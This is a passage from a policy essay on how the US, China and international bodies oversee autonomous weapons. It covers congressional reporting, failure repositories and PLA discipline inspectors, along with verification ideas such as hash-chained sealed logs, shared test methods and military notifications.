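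Together, these duties let the defence committees see when the Pentagon changes, applies or waives its rules. They are less useful when a service decides that the rules for autonomous weapons don't apply. If the navy classes the patrol boat as semi-autonomous because it intends an operator to select every target, the boat needs no senior review, so there is no waiver and may be nothing to report. A committee could question that classification only if it already knew about the boat.

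The Pentagon tells the public much less than it used to. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. By 2023 officials had stopped discussing particular weapons, and one told DefenseScoop only that the new process had begun and that the details were classified. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew the limits on the patrol boat could exploit them. But an annual count of approvals, refusals and waivers would at least show whether the reviewers ever refuse, and it would be of almost no use to an enemy.

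### Keeping records of failures

An autonomous boat might misidentify a fishing vessel as an attacker, then lose track of it in fog before firing. Without a record of this near miss, the boat's engineers may not learn of the fault until a boat sinks a civilian vessel.

The Senate bill would create a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House has proposed a programme for incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI, MeriTalk reports. A House subcommittee draft also called for requirements on "auditability" and the "rapid revalidation" of autonomous weapons, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). Like the Senate's design requirements, these are still proposals.

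A repository's usefulness depends on the reports people send it. Since 1976, American aviation has encouraged candor by having pilots report mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and by waiving most penalties for unintentional violations. A sailor who must report a near miss to the officer who writes his evaluations has less reason to be candid.

The 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A program that 20 specialists use to rank thousands of targets would fall below the threshold.

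A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would impose reporting duties on companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it material. These reports would help when the fault is in the model, but not when a sound model works from an old database, as may have happened at Minab.

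### Who inspects the PLA

Additional Protocol I obliges China to review its new weapons, but China offers "precious little visibility" into those reviews, Mako writes for the Lieber Institute. He adds that other major powers are hardly more open about the autonomous weapons they are building.

Chinese military testing regulations that took effect in February 2022 require performance tests, then operational tests before a weapon enters general service, then assessment while units are using it. The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department manages the system. China's diplomats say a weapon is acceptable only if a person can suspend it. Official summaries of the regulations emphasise realistic combat conditions but don't explain how testers would check that a person can suspend a weapon.

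Critics of China argue that no independent body can hold the state to such promises, because the Party sets the limits and can move them. In principle the legislature, the National People's Congress, could do so, since China's constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible to it. But the constitution requires the State Council, the civilian government, to report on its work to the legislature, and places no such duty on the chairman. The Administrative Litigation Law also bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in national defence.

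In 1945 the educator Huang Yanpei asked Mao Zedong how the Communists would avoid the decay that had ended every dynasty, and Mao replied that the people would supervise the government. Xi Jinping has since added a second answer, "self-revolution", meaning that the Party polices itself. In the armed forces, discipline inspectors do this work. Reforms in 2016 placed teams of them in the Central Military Commission's departments and the regional commands, and made them report to the centre so that they would not depend on the officers they inspected.

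These inspectors have real power, but they can act late. Li Shangfu was in charge of weapons testing as head of the Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022, and then became defence minister. The Party expelled him for taking and giving bribes, but not until June 2024.

But discipline inspectors enforce loyalty and honesty, not statements made in Geneva. If the leaders approved a boat that nobody could suspend, the officer who fielded it would have broken no rule that inspectors enforce. The critics are therefore right about China's promises to other countries, but wrong if they mean that nobody checks Chinese weapons or officers. The system is better suited to auditing war control, which requires officers to obey the leaders, than a limit on the leaders.

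American institutions can't force the Pentagon to discuss a particular weapon in public either, but they have oversight powers with no visible counterpart in China. GAO audited Hegseth's cuts and published figures that embarrassed him, and Congress can restore the money.

### The Red Cross, inquiries and courts

A supporter of meaningful human control would want the weapons review to cover the operator's knowledge as well as the weapon. Few states reveal enough about their reviews for an outsider to tell whether the reviews do this. Britain published a description of its process in 2016, and since 1974 Sweden has had a standing delegation that brings in legal, medical and technical experts. Publishing the method reveals no secrets about a weapon, though it doesn't show how well the state applied it.

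Once a weapon is in use, the Red Cross can raise concerns with commanders, but it cannot demand the weapon's logs. It raises these concerns mostly in confidence, which helps it reach places others can't but means the public rarely learns what it found.

UN inquiries publish their findings, as the mission that examined the Minab strike did. Photographs, munition fragments and witnesses can be enough to count the dead and find grounds to suspect a war crime. But the mission would need records that only the United States holds to establish whether a reviewer saw the alert about old intelligence, or how many seconds the reviewer had.

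Additional Protocol I created a permanent fact-finding commission, but it can investigate only if the states concerned consent, and its first investigation came in 2017. The International Criminal Court has stronger powers, but neither China nor the United States is a member. Iran is not a member either, so the court could hear the Minab case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred it. A prosecutor would also have to prove that a particular person committed a crime. Poor human control is not a crime in itself, and it may help the defence, since an operator who didn't understand the software can say that she never meant to hit civilians.

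A treaty could help by defining what counts as a breach and requiring states to keep the evidence. The CCW's amended protocol on mines, which binds both China and the United States, is a useful precedent. It requires that at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still work after 120 days. Parties also file annual reports. A protocol on autonomous weapons could likewise specify how reliably a weapon must cease fire when its communications link fails. But the mines protocol has no inspectors, so each state checks its own mines. The experts drafting an instrument in 2027 and 2028 would have to decide whether to accept that arrangement again.

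### One drone, two settings

While New START was in force, inspectors could verify compliance with much of it by counting missiles and bombers, which are large and can't be copied like software. Autonomy is harder to verify because the same drone can switch between supervised and unsupervised operation.

A drone might find a target, send a picture to an operator and wait for approval. If its owner changes one setting, the software approves each target itself after 20 seconds. The airframe, warhead and camera stay the same. A rival who watches 40 attacks sees a pause of about 20 seconds before each one under either setting, so watching doesn't help the rival tell which setting is on.

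Inspectors would learn more by reading the drone's code, but their government might then learn how to deceive the drone. They would also need to confirm that the other 5,000 drones ran the same code and would keep running it after the inspectors left. A chip could report which version was installed, but the inspected state would probably have supplied the chip, so its reports might be false.

Rivals can gather some evidence about human control by monitoring a drone's radio signals. A drone that transmits nothing can't be sending its operator video, and one that finds new targets while its link is jammed isn't under supervision. This evidence can mislead, because the operator may have chosen the target before the link failed.

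### Sealed logs, shared tests and notices

With a **sealed log**, a state could commit itself to its records without revealing them. A program called a hash function, written H below, turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the file produces a different fingerprint. Each day the navy would calculate:

today's fingerprint = H(yesterday's fingerprint + today's records)

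The navy would deposit a fingerprint of each day's records with a neutral body. If a boat sank the wrong vessel, the navy could release that day's records, and the body could check them against the fingerprint. Because each fingerprint includes the one before, nobody could change an earlier day's records without being detected.

The method proves only that nobody has altered the records since the deposit. It can't detect an entry that was false when it was made. A boat that sinks with its link jammed may take its last records with it, and the state could refuse to open the records it does have. The log could show that the lieutenant pressed "approve" after 20 seconds, but not whether she understood what the score of 94 meant.

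States could also agree on **shared test methods**, such as how to jam a link or what a decoy ambulance should look like, while keeping their results secret. Shared methods would help countries with few testers and give a definite meaning to a state's claim that its weapon had "passed". But tests of rare failures need many trials. A weapon that wrongly attacks once in 100 trials on average has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. To be equally confident of catching a weapon that errs once in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials, and they may have to start again after a major software update.

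**Notification** requires the least of states. China and the United States agreed in 2014 to notify each other of major military activities, and they could extend the agreement to uncrewed patrols. One navy might announce that its uncrewed boats will stay within a marked area until 18:00 and won't approach within two kilometres of a crewed ship.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
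|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs | Changes to the records after the deposit | False entries, lost records, what the operator understood |
| Shared test methods | What a state means by "passed" | The results, and whether the fielded software is the version tested |
| Notification | Where and when a system will operate, and what it should not do there | Who or what chooses its targets |

Notification is the most promising of these between rivals, because the other side can check such a promise with its own radar. A boat that leaves its announced area has broken the promise whether a person or a program was steering. This verifies limits on behaviour rather than human control, but an opponent trying to avoid a war probably cares more about the limits. Sealed logs are better suited to a state's own courts and auditors, who can order the state to open them.

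### Judging war control by its results

Outsiders can see how long a crisis lasted, how far it spread, which weapons each side used and how many people died, though they can't read the orders China's leaders gave. War control is therefore the easiest of the doctrines to partly judge without access to anyone's software.

A crisis that stays small is weak evidence of good control, because luck or an opponent's restraint can also keep it small. The same is true of the crises on Zhang Tuosheng's list. Suppose that 80% of crises stay limited when a government has good control, and 60% do when it doesn't. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that control is good should raise that to only 57% after seeing one crisis stay limited. Four such crises in a row would raise it to 76%, if they were independent. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would give much the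 same result. A wider war doesn't prove that control failed either, since the doctrine lets leaders escalate on purpose.

Timing is better evidence of control. If a government announces that its navy will stop boarding merchant ships and boardings end everywhere within hours, its orders are evidently reaching the captains. If boardings end in one strait but continue for three days in another, something is wrong with the chain of command, even if nobody dies.

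It also helps if both sides published the rule beforehand. In 1996 China and India agreed that neither would open fire within two kilometres of their disputed border. When their soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in June 2020, at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died, but both sides used clubs and stones and neither fired a gun. This is fairly strong evidence that both armies could enforce a limit on weapons even in a deadly fight, but much weaker evidence about who controlled the fight itself. It may have been a local quarrel that escalated, or commanders may have allowed it.
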